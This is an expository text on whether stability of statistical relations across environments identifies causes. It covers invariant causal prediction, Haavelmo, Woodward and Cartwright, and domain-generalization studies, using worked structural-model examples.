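# When stability across environments fails to pick out causes

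## Environments, causes and the test for stability

A statistical relation is stable across environments when it takes the same form in data from different places, periods or experimental conditions. For example, a blood marker may predict survival equally well in ten hospitals, or a regression coefficient may be the same in every country where economists estimate it. Many people take this stability as a sign of causation, reasoning that accidental associations shift with local circumstances while a cause works the same way wherever it operates. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the link between causes and stability back to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Over the past decade or so, statisticians have used this link to build tests, and machine-learning researchers have used it to build training methods.

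This reasoning draws on a correct theorem but also includes a step that does not follow. To tell them apart, we need some exact definitions and one small example.

### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. The example has three equations:

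- X = N_X, where the noise N_X has variance v
- Y = X + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 1
- Z = Y + N_Z, where N_Z has variance w

All the noise is normally distributed with mean zero. Y is the target, the variable someone wants to predict or explain, and X and Z are features, the measured variables available for predicting it. X might be the pollen a patient breathes in, Y the resulting inflammation, and Z the symptom score the patient writes on a form.

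Each equation specifies how the variable on its left is produced, and the equation and its noise together make up that variable's mechanism. X is a direct cause of Y because it appears in Y's equation. Z is an effect of Y. X also influences Z, but only through Y, so Y is a mediator between them.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If we drop Y, the remaining equation is Z = X + (N_Y + N_Z), and X becomes a direct cause of Z. In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that leaving out a mediator makes its causes direct causes, and that the shortened equation is still a valid causal one as long as nobody intervenes on the missing variable.

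An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, work with several kinds. A do-intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, while a noise intervention only rescales or shifts the variable's noise. Fixing X at 3 moves the mean of Y to 3. Fixing Z at 3 leaves the mean of Y at 0, just as writing a higher score on the form does not increase a patient's inflammation. Z is still useful for prediction, because a doctor who only reads a 3 on the form should, with v = w = 1, predict an inflammation of 2.

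An environment is a condition under which someone collected data, with its own distribution over the same variables. Bühlmann's examples are ten countries and successive blocks of time in an economic series. Peters and colleagues also allow laboratory interventions, and their method does not require knowing which variables the interventions changed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to natural experiments, in which the noise distributions shift and the mechanisms stay the same.

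The example has two environments, A and B. Both have w = 1, but v = 1 in A and v = 4 in B, so B differs from A by a noise intervention on X that doubles its standard deviation. When Y is regressed on a single feature, the slope is their covariance divided by the feature's variance.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 5 |
| Variance of Z | 3 | 6 |
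| Slope of Y on X | 1/1 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Slope of Y on Z | 2/3 = 0.667 | 5/6 = 0.833 |

The slope on the cause stays the same and the slope on the effect changes, although neither Y's mechanism nor Z's has changed. Z is a noisy reading of Y, so the best guess of Y shrinks the reading towards the mean, by an amount that depends on how much Y varies. In B, the real differences between patients are larger relative to the error in the form, so the best guess should shrink the reading less.

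### Invariant sets

Comparing slopes is a rough version of the test, and the exact version compares whole distributions. Let S be a set of features and X_S their values. S is an invariant set, or informally a "stable" one, if the conditional distribution P_e(Y | X_S = x) is the same in every observed environment e, for each value x. The empty set is also a candidate, and it is invariant when Y has the same distribution in all of those environments. In the example it is not invariant, because the variance of Y is 2 in A and 5 in B.

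The definition can also be stated using a label E that names each record's environment. S is invariant exactly when Y is independent of E given X_S, meaning that once X_S is known, a record's environment adds no information about Y. This is equivalent to the original definition because independence means that P(Y | X_S, E = e), which is another way of writing P_e(Y | X_S), does not depend on e. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, use the independence form because it also covers nonlinear relations and environments that vary continuously.

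Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that the comparison is meaningful only at values of X_S that occur in every environment. If pollen exposure ranged from 0 to 1 in one town and from 5 to 6 in another, the towns would have no values in common, and {X} would pass the test only because no comparison was possible.

A feature can have equal slopes across environments and still not be an invariant set. Peters and colleagues construct a case in which one feature has similar slopes in two environments but fails because the scatter around the line differs. In a case from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the slope is 2 in both environments, the leftover noise has the same mean and variance in both, and only the finer shape of the noise distribution differs. That feature is not an invariant set either, but a test that compares only slopes and variances cannot detect this.

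Invariance is a property of sets of features, and a set containing only one direct cause can fail the test for it. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise of variance 1, and X2 = X1 + U. A regression of Y on X1 alone leaves U in the residual (the part of Y the regression does not explain), so the residual variance is 1 plus the variance of U. If an environment raises the variance of U from 1 to 4, the residual variance rises from 2 to 5, and {X1} fails the test. A regression on both X1 and X2 leaves only the noise, so {X1, X2} passes. An unstable relation between one feature and the target is therefore poor evidence that the feature is not a cause.

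### Why the direct causes pass

The theorem requires that no environment change the target's mechanism and that no hidden variable link the target to its direct causes. The target's equation is Y = f(X_D, N_Y), where D is the set of direct causes.

1. Under the condition on the mechanism, the function f and the distribution of N_Y are the same in every environment.
2. Under the condition on hidden variables, N_Y is independent of X_D in every environment. Knowing that X_D = x therefore leaves the distribution of N_Y as it was.
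3. So, given X_D = x, the target is distributed as f(x, N_Y). Nothing in that expression depends on e, and D is an invariant set.

Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and it is. All the work is in the conditions. The environments may do anything they like to the features, including changing which features influence which, as long as they keep away from Y's own equation. (An environment that does act on Y is a common trouble in practice and gets its own check later.)

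Without the condition on hidden variables, a direct cause can fail the test. Suppose we change the example so that X = H + U and Y = X + H + N_Y, where H is an unmeasured variable with variance 1. X is still a direct cause of Y, with a true coefficient of 1. But if U has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the slope of Y on X is 1.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second, so X fails the test. Borriero and colleagues show that a hidden mediator does not cause this problem, because leaving it out still gives a valid equation with independent noise. Even with H present, subtracting 1 times X from Y leaves H + N_Y, which has variance 2 in both environments. Peters and colleagues use this fact to build a weaker form of the test, which is much harder to compute because it cannot rely on ordinary regression to find the coefficient.

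The same conditions determine how an analyst may split a single dataset into environments. The splitting variable must not be an effect of the target. Splitting patients by Z, for instance, would put those with unusually high N_Y mostly into the high-scoring half. The noise would then differ between the halves, and the true cause could fail the test even though no mechanism had changed. Splitting by a variable that precedes the target in time avoids this problem, but that variable could still act on the target directly.

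### Invariant causal prediction

Economists had long known that causal relations are invariant. Peters and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, using invariance to search for causes. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works as follows.

1. Choose an error level α, say 0.05. For every set of features, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the set is invariant.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
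3. Return the features that belong to all of the kept sets. If no set survives, return nothing.

In the linear case, a quick test of one set pools the data from all environments, regresses Y on the features in the set, and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. For {Z} in the example, with equal amounts of data from A and B, the pooled slope is 0.778 and the residual variance is 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B. With a large enough sample, the test detects this difference and rejects {Z}. The two sets that pass are {X} and {X, Z}, and the only feature they share is X.

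The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the output is a direct cause. The output is the intersection of the sets the test keeps, so if the test keeps D, the set of direct causes, the output cannot contain anything outside D. Since D is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Testing thousands of sets requires no correction because the guarantee depends only on whether the test keeps D. Wrongly keeping some other set can only make the output smaller.

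ICP is not guaranteed to find any causes. With a single environment, the empty set is trivially invariant, so the true output is empty. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that the output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues also got an empty output when they analyzed United Nations data on fertility, with continents as environments and nine candidate features. Three sets of features passed the invariance test. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic and social measures. The intersection was empty even though every set included some measure of child mortality, because the two rates are so highly correlated that either could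 stand in for the other.

When ICP does return causes, its record is good, but the evidence is limited. Peters and colleagues applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 unmodified samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They withheld the relevant deletions from the analysis and used them afterwards to check the predictions. ICP named eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check this way, and six were right, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. No competing method got more than two of its top eight right. Still, eight pairs is very few for a network of that size, and the researchers counted indirect effects as successes.

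The guarantee also depends on the test being suitable for the data. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example where a linear test fails. The target is Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise, and X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + noise is an effect of it, with equal noise variances throughout. The environments shift X1. A straight-line regression on X1 misses the curve, so the test rejects {X1}, the true set of direct causes. The regression of Y on X1 and X2 together happens to be exactly linear, so only {X1, X2} passes. ICP then wrongly returns X2 as a cause.

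More flexible tests can also err. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for a nonlinear test wrongly rejected the direct causes in 49 percent and 100 percent of runs with linear mechanisms, against an intended 5 percent. The design he chose did so in 6 to 9 percent of runs, depending on the mechanism. With 1,000 features and a sample size of 1,000, the intersection still contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run. At a sample size of 2,000 it contained none, though over only eight runs.

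If a hidden variable violates the assumptions by linking the target to its causes, the population version of the output can include indirect causes as well as direct ones, but Peters and colleagues prove that it still includes no features that aren't causes. Their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that no influences in the system exactly cancel one another.

Testing every set of features also takes a lot of computation, because p features give 2^p sets, more than a million for p = 20. Peters and colleagues tested all 8,192 sets of thirteen variables in a study of which American pupils go on to earn a degree, and 1,565 passed. For the yeast genes, they first narrowed the candidates to ten per target and tested sets of at most three. Some shortcut of this kind seems unavoidable. Gu and colleagues prove that even for linear relations, it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share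 any set of features with the same non-zero regression coefficients. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in every case within a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

### The step that does not follow

The theorem states that, under the two conditions, the set of the target's direct causes is invariant. It does not establish the converse, that the members of an invariant set are causes. Bühlmann writes the two implications as opposite arrows and notes that the theorem leaves open which other sets are invariant. In the running example, {X, Z} is also invariant, even though Z is an effect. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists further cases, including symmetries and periodic patterns that hold across many environments without corresponding to any mechanism.

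ICP's guarantee covers only the features that every passing set shares. ICP does not treat any passing set as a set of causes, and Peters and colleagues call the members of such sets only "plausible causal predictors". Someone who has found one stable relation has one passing set and has usually not tested the other sets, so the guarantee does not yet apply to any feature in that set.

How much that matters depends on how the relation will be used. A stable effect is often good enough for forecasting, but not for planning an intervention. The checks therefore start with the intended use, followed by a list of every set of variables that passes and then a review of possible errors. A spurious correlate, which is neither a cause nor an effect of the target, can pass because no observed environment happened to disturb it. An effect can pass alongside the causes if its own mechanism stayed fixed,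 as Z's did in A and B. A mediator can pass and make the cause that acts through it look irrelevant. The true causes can fail if an environment acted on the target itself. If these errors can't be ruled out, the usual remedy is to add an environment chosen to separate the candidates. Features learned by a model are open to the same errors and are harder to inspect. This includes features learned through invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that seeks a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment.

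## Deciding what the stable relation is needed for

A relation that has been stable so far can support three claims. Suppose that in ten hospitals, patients with the same symptom score have the same average inflammation. An analyst might claim only that this held in those ten hospitals. She might claim that it will also hold in other hospitals of a stated kind, such as all those that use the same form. Or she might claim that changing a patient's score would change the inflammation.

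| Claim | What it licenses | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed stability: the relation held in the environments on record | Describing those environments and pooling their data | A test for differences, with enough data to detect one that matters |
| Wider stability: the relation will hold throughout a stated class of environments | Forecasting the target within that class | Reasons why changes within the class leave the relation alone, and good forecasts in environments kept out of the fitting |
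| Causation: changing the feature would change the target | Acting on the feature in order to change the target | An experiment that sets the feature, or environments plus assumptions strong enough to rule out other explanations |

Wider stability does not imply causation. The score may track inflammation in every hospital in the country, but changing the recorded score would not cure anyone. A causal relation can also vary between environments. Nastl and Hardt note in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

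### Autonomy and the car on a flat road

In 1944 Haavelmo used a car to illustrate the difference between observed and wider stability. Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting relation may be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed on that road. But it depends on the engine and the road staying as they were during the tests, so it can fail when any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after all such changes.

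Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A structure is a complete list of a system's mechanisms. A relation is true in some of the structures that the system might realistically have and false in others, and the larger the share in which it is true, the more autonomous it is. An equation that combines several mechanisms is usually less autonomous than each of them, because a change in any one can break it. In the running example, the slope of Y on Z is (v + 1)/(v + 1 + w), so it changes with pollen exposure and would also change if patients filled in the form less carefully, while the slope on X would stay at 1.

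Autonomy concerns all the changes that could happen, including those that haven't happened and so aren't in the data. Haavelmo's economic example was the demand for a good, which depends on its price, on income and on the general cost of living. If these three have moved together for years, a different equation in the same variables may fit the data even better than the true demand equation, but it will fail once the price moves on its own. Haavelmo concluded that finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge of the system, and he called the task an art.

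The relation between the car's throttle and its speed is causal, even though it is fragile. Opening the throttle makes the car go faster, but the increase uphill differs from the one measured on a flat road.

### Woodward's interventions on the cause

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causal explanation on invariance, a kind of stability. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) required explanations to use invariant generalizations. A generalization is invariant in his sense if it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and would continue to hold under interventions on the cause.

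His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out what counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y. The outside influence must set X by itself, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a separate route. A coin toss that decides who gets a drug meets these conditions, but a doctor's choice to give the drug to the sickest patients does not, because sickness also affects recovery directly. This notion is narrower than the one used for structural causal models, which also allows changes to the target's own mechanism.

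The relation has to describe correctly what would happen if someone carried out the intervention, even if nobody can. It doesn't have to hold under every intervention. For example, a spring lengthens in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great, and Woodward counts this relation as invariant over the range where it holds.

Stability over background conditions is a different property, which a relation has if it still holds when something other than the cause changes. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, gives the example of Samantha, who has genes for dark skin and lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. She cannot read. In that society, an intervention on her genes would change whether she can read, so the relation holds under intervention. It would disappear in a society without the racism. The symptom score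 may show the opposite pattern, where its relation to inflammation holds across every season, age group and hospital but fails when someone alters the score by hand.

In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Woodward argues that we need invariance, rather than stability in general, to distinguish explanatory generalizations from others. This matters when comparing hospitals or countries, because they differ mostly in background conditions. Such comparisons support a causal claim mainly when something changed the supposed cause without also affecting the outcome in another way.

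### What Cartwright's theorems prove

Woodward's account leaves open whether invariance is a sure sign of causation. Cartwright (2003), in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, shows that the answer depends on what varies. Her theorems cover deterministic linear systems, in which every quantity is an exact weighted sum of its causes. She takes causal laws as basic and assumes that no two quantities cause each other, that an effect has only one set of weights for a given set of causes, and that replacing a cause in a law with that cause's own causes gives another law. She also assumes that every functional relation between quantities follows from causal laws, which rules out relations that hold by coincidence.

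Her first theorem says that a true equation states a causal law exactly when it still holds under every replacement of the laws for its right-hand variables with set values, singly and in any combination. Suppose C causes both X and Y, with X = C and Y = 2C. Then Y = 2X is true, although X does not cause Y. If we replace the law X = C with X = 5, Y is still 2C, so in general Y = 2X fails. Y = 2C still holds when C is set to a value.

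If the laws stay fixed and only the value of C varies, X and Y change together and Y = 2X always holds. Data from ten hospitals with different values of C would all seem to confirm a false causal claim. Cartwright concludes that invariance under this kind of variation is not a test of causation, because every true equation is invariant in this way.

Cartwright's second group of theorems therefore replaces invariance with the correct prediction of changes. Each variable now has its own outside cause, which can vary independently of the others, as in X = C + U and Y = C + V. If C, U and V are independent with variance 1, the regression slope of Y on X is 0.5. If U rises by 1 while C and V stay fixed, X rises by 1 and the slope predicts a rise of 0.5 in Y, but Y does not change. Cartwright proves that a regression equation has the right causal weights exactly when it correctly predicts the change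 in the effect for every such variation in its right-hand variables.

This test is hard to apply because all the other outside causes must stay constant, including ones the analyst doesn't know about. If C happened to rise by 1 whenever U did, X would rise by 2 and Y by 1, as the false equation predicts. When the right-hand variables influence one another, the analyst must know how before she can work out what changes to expect. Cartwright adds that the right variation sometimes occurs naturally, without deliberate manipulation, and that manipulation doesn't guarantee it, since placebo effects can spoil an experiment.

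In *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, Kawalec (2013) disputes the first theorem. He argues that under a more constrained notion of intervention, some correct causal laws are not invariant, and that the proof in the other direction relies heavily on modelling assumptions. Cartwright also concedes that, in practice, she does not know how to judge whether a planned randomized experiment would replace a law or only vary a value within the existing laws. Someone comparing ten hospitals usually knows even less about what made them differ.

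### How machine-learning texts move between the claims

Because "invariant" can refer to any of the three claims, a text can move from one to another without marking the change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, does so within a page. Its example is much like the running one, with X1 causing Y and Y causing X2. The variance σ² of both X1 and the noise in Y is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The slope of Y on X1 is 1 in both environments, while the slope of Y on X2 is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second.

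So far the claim is about observed stability. Arjovsky and colleagues then consider a much larger class of environments, including one that fixes X2 at a million, and point out that only the predictor based on X1 alone has finite error across the whole class. They add that this predictor correctly describes how Y responds to interventions. They find this compelling because "invariance is a statistically testable quantity that we can measure to discover causation".

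All of this is true of the example because they wrote down its equations. Data from the two environments could test only the first part. If the variance of the noise in X2 had also doubled, from 1 to 2, the slope of Y on X2 would have been the same in both environments (20/21 and 40/42), and the same measurement would have falsely indicated that X2 affects Y. They do say in their introduction that stable correlations should carry over to new environments only under certain conditions.

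Other texts also move between causation and stability. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes one method of causal feature selection that actually searches for an invariant set, which need not consist of causes. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) says that causal models generalize well because they depend on stable causal relationships, though it states that this inference requires the data to include all the causes. *Causal Regularization* (2019) mentions a growing belief that generalizing across domains requires causal models. That claim is much stronger, and researchers have since tested it.

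### Whether good forecasts need causes

A theorem supports the belief. Suppose the features include every direct cause of the target, the target's mechanism never changes, and new environments can change the features in any way. Then the predictor based on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error. If a predictor puts any weight on an effect of the target, an intervention on that effect can make its error arbitrarily large. Under milder changes, though, a predictor that uses other features can have a much smaller error than the one based on the direct causes.

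The class of environments determines how mild the changes are. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give the example of naming the animal in a photograph. If every photograph comes from the animal's natural habitat, the background is informative, so a predictor that ignores it is not the best one. If the class includes photographs taken in total darkness, even the animal's appearance has no stable relation to its name. They prove that a predictor based on an invariant feature is the best worst-case choice if the class contains, for every environment, a modified one in which the other features add no information. In the photograph example, the modified environment could be a studio shot with the same light and a blank background.

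Nastl and Hardt ran tests on ordinary data, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. They sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target and are unlikely to be influenced by it. "Arguably causal" features include these and any others that plausibly influence the target. In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were only arguably causal. Six were anticausal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

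They trained 42,000 models and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the original and new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also dropped less between domains than that of models with only the causal features, significantly so in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Special training methods such as IRM never beat models with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could be compared.

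This is strong evidence against discarding non-causes by default, but weaker evidence about causes as such. For hospital mortality, the small set had 5 features and the full set had 7,491, so the small set lost a great deal of information along with any unstable relations. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, and in 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all features. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, only the idea that its assumptions hold in data like these. They also found an odd exception when predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. A few smaller sets of features beat the full set, and all of them left out the skill the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause.

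In a reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race in the income task and age in the health-coverage task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. For many of the non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables were interfering. Either way, the comparison was not between stable causes and unstable correlates.

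They also ran a simulation with y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the causal feature and r represents the other features. In training s is 1. Using all features is better if s is still 1 in the test data, but using x alone is better if s is −1. With independent features, a single r, and b and all variances equal to 1, the expected squared error is 1 + s² without r and 1 + (1 − s)² with it. Dropping r therefore reduces the error only when s is below one half. The simulation illustrates well how large a shift has to be before dropping r helps, but it has little to do with causation. As written, r appears in the equation that generates y, which would make it a direct cause with a changing coefficient.

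Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the problem to hidden variables that influence both the features and the target and whose distribution changes between environments. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improves the predictions, even though it is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. Their slides for a 2026 conference talk, *When Shifts Happen*, compare the same kinds of feature sets. With gradient boosting, accuracy in new environments was 69.9 percent for causal features, 76.7 percent for arguably causal ones and 77.0 percent for all features. With a neural network, the figures were 69.7, 73.8 and 73.3. Almost all of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features.

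Some newer tests favour causal features. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses approximate causal structure to guide how it constructs new features. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based systems. On census data from other states and years, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its original performance. The census result is more informative, because the artificial shifts were designed to leave the mechanisms intact, and theory favours causes under that condition. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tests ways to predict whether a language model will answer correctly. When the type of input changed, the most reliable predictors were internal features that the model causally uses to produce its answers. This setting is also unusually favourable, because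 researchers can intervene on a model's internals to check which features matter, whereas census data are only observational.

### Good for forecasting, useless for action

Missing causes explain much of this mixed record, and a small example from *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) shows how. The target is Y = C1 + C2 + noise. C1 is unmeasured, but a third variable, X = C1 − C2 + noise, is measured and has no influence on Y. C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. Since X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, X helps recover the missing cause. The best forecast from C2 alone is C2, and the best forecast from both is 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X. If an analyst fits these two rules and then applies them unchanged, the expected squared errors are as follows.

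| What changes in the new environment | Error using C2 only | Error using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X gains extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause shifts, including X more than halves the error, because X shifts along with it. Including X increases the error only when X itself is disturbed by extra noise with a variance above 2. A forecaster should therefore keep X if they expect the hidden cause to shift, and drop it if they expect that much noise in X. Some disturbances can be detected before any values of Y arrive, since extra noise in X raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C2. Zuo and Wang use such signs to choose features separately for each new environment. Their method predicted better than fixed choices in simulations and two applications, although the gain on census income data was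 small.

A few labelled cases from the new environment can also settle the choice. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a prediction of skin cancer in which two sets of predictors are invariant: the causes alone, and the causes plus one symptom that happens not to shift. The larger set can predict better, but the analyst does not know in advance whether the symptom has shifted. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably between two candidates takes a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their expected squared errors, so a difference of 0.5 takes about a hundredth as many cases as a difference of 0.005. They find causal knowledge most useful when shifts are large, because large shifts tend to produce large differences in error.

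None of this helps someone who wants to change Y. Acting on a feature creates a new environment, often unlike any on record. If someone raises X by 2, the forecast 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X goes up by 1, but Y doesn't change. Even the coefficient on C2, the true cause, is misleading, because raising C2 by 1 raises Y by 1, not 1.5. The extra 0.5 arises because, among cases with the same X, a higher C2 tends to go with a higher C1.

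## Listing every set of features that passes the test

Before acting on a stable feature, an analyst should test every set of features and list all those that pass, even if the first relation she found looks convincing. If {X} and another set both pass, they may point to different causes, and the test gives no reason to prefer one.

### Two of the four sets pass

The running example has two features, so there are four possible sets. For each set, the table shows the results of a separate regression in each environment. Environments A and B differ only in the variance of X, which is 1 in A and 4 in B.

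| Set | Environment A | Environment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Fails |
| {X} | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Passes |
| {Z} | Slope 0.667, residual variance 0.667 | Slope 0.833, residual variance 0.833 | Fails |
| {X, Z} | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Passes |

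{X, Z} passes even though Z is an effect. Once we know X, the only unknown part of Y is its noise N_Y, and Z − X equals N_Y + N_Z. Both noise terms have variance 1, so the best guess for N_Y is half of Z − X, and the best guess for Y is 0.5·X + 0.5·Z. This calculation doesn't involve the variance of X, so {X, Z} would still pass however much pollen exposure varied. Only an environment that changed how patients fill in the form would make it fail.

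The larger set also predicts better, with an error variance of 0.5 instead of 1, so an analyst who picked the most accurate passing set would pick the one that includes an effect of Y. She would also underestimate the effect of X on Y, because its coefficient in that regression is 0.5 and its true effect is 1.

### Which sets pass in general

Patel proves a theorem about the whole list. He assumes, as before, that no environment changes the target's mechanism and that no hidden variable links the target to its causes. He then adds two conditions on the environments:

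- **The condition on causes.** Every set that lacks a direct cause fails. That is, for each such set, the distribution of the target given the set differs between at least two environments.
- **The condition on effects.** Every set that contains an effect of the target fails, in the same sense.

Under these conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect. The two conditions rule out all other sets by definition, so we only have to prove that the remaining ones pass. Given the direct causes, the target varies only through its own noise, which is independent of every feature that is not an effect. Adding such features to the direct causes therefore doesn't change the target's conditional distribution.

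The conditions nearly state the conclusion, and Patel acknowledges that he does not derive them from anything simpler. The theorem is still useful because it shows how many sets can pass the test and which others pass when a condition fails. If two of ten features are direct causes and three are effects, each of the other five can be included or left out, so 32 sets pass even in the ideal case.

The list gains sets that contain effects when the condition on effects fails, as with {X, Z}, and sets that leave out direct causes when the condition on causes fails. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where X1, X2 and the noise are independent with variance 1, and the second environment raises only the variance of X1, to 4. A regression on X1 alone leaves X2 in the residual, but X2 varies equally in both environments, so the residual variance is 2 in both and {X1} passes. The full list is {X1} and {X1,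 X2}. It has the same form as {X} and {X, Z} in the running example, although X2 is a direct cause and Z is an effect. A feature unrelated to the target would also produce such a list. So when a feature appears in only some of the passing sets, the list alone does not show whether it is a cause, an effect or unrelated to the target.

Disturbing every direct cause does not guarantee the condition on causes either, because influences can cancel. Peters and colleagues give an example with Y = X1 + X2 + noise and X2 = −X1 + noise. The two paths from X1 to Y cancel, so if X1 and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has mean 0 and variance 2. If X1 is then fixed at 0 in a second environment and X2 at 0 in a third, Y has the same mean and variance in both, so the empty set passes.

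The condition on causes is enough to make the direct causes the unique smallest invariant set, because it implies that every invariant set contains all the direct causes, and the direct causes form an invariant set themselves. This holds even if larger invariant sets also contain effects, which is why {X} is the smallest set in the running example. The condition on effects matters to someone who has found one invariant set and wants to know whether it could contain effects.

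The theorem also provides a rough check on a real list. If both conditions hold and the test makes no errors, the number of passing sets is a power of two, and the features they all share also form a passing set. Neither of the long lists described earlier fits this pattern. In the study of American pupils, the number of passing sets was 1,565, which is not a power of two. In the United Nations fertility data, the passing sets had no feature in common, yet the empty set failed. In both cases, either the environments or the assumptions did not meet the theorem's conditions, or the test made errors.

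### Rules for choosing from the list

Several methods can turn a list into an answer, and their answers can differ. Let P be the outdoor pollen count, and let X1 and X2 be the pollen a patient breathes at home and at work, each equal to P plus its own noise. Inflammation is Y = X1 + X2 + noise. Each noise term has variance 1, and P has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

Five of the eight sets pass. {X1, X2} passes because it is the set of direct causes. {P} passes because Y equals 2P plus noise of variance 3 in both environments. The other three passing sets are {P, X1}, {P, X2} and {P, X1, X2}. A passing set is minimal if it contains no smaller passing set, so the minimal sets here are {P} and {X1, X2}.

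| Rule | Answer in the running example | Answer in the pollen example |
|---|---|---|
| Features common to all passing sets (ICP) | X | None |
| Smallest passing set | X | P |
| All members of minimal passing sets | X | P, X1 and X2 |
| Minimal passing set with the lowest prediction error | X | X1 and X2 |

ICP returns nothing in the pollen example, which is uninformative but not false. The smallest-set rule returns P, which is only an indirect cause. Patel suggests that the condition on causes will hold if, for each direct cause, some environment shifts its distribution given the other direct causes, as long as no influences cancel out. The pollen example meets that requirement, but {P} still passes the test, so the requirement is too weak.

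The third rule comes from *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022), which proves that every member of a minimal invariant set is a direct or indirect cause of the target. If we remove everything except the causes from an invariant set, what remains is still invariant. A minimal set has no smaller invariant subset, so it contains only causes. The proof assumes faithfulness, but the result holds even when there are hidden variables. Indirect causes are often good enough for planning an intervention, since lowering the outdoor pollen count would reduce inflammation just as surely as lowering the exposure at home.

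Mogensen and colleagues also work out exactly which direct causes ICP can find. The environment must act either on the direct cause itself or on another cause of the target that the direct cause directly influences. In the pollen example, the environment acts only on P, so neither X1 nor X2 qualifies.

Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024) propose the fourth rule in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*. Among features that are not effects, no set predicts the target better than the direct causes, and any set that predicts equally well must contain them. In the pollen example, {X1, X2} has an error variance of 1 and {P} has 3. The rule must compare only minimal sets, because if it compared all the passing sets in the running example, it would choose {X, Z}.

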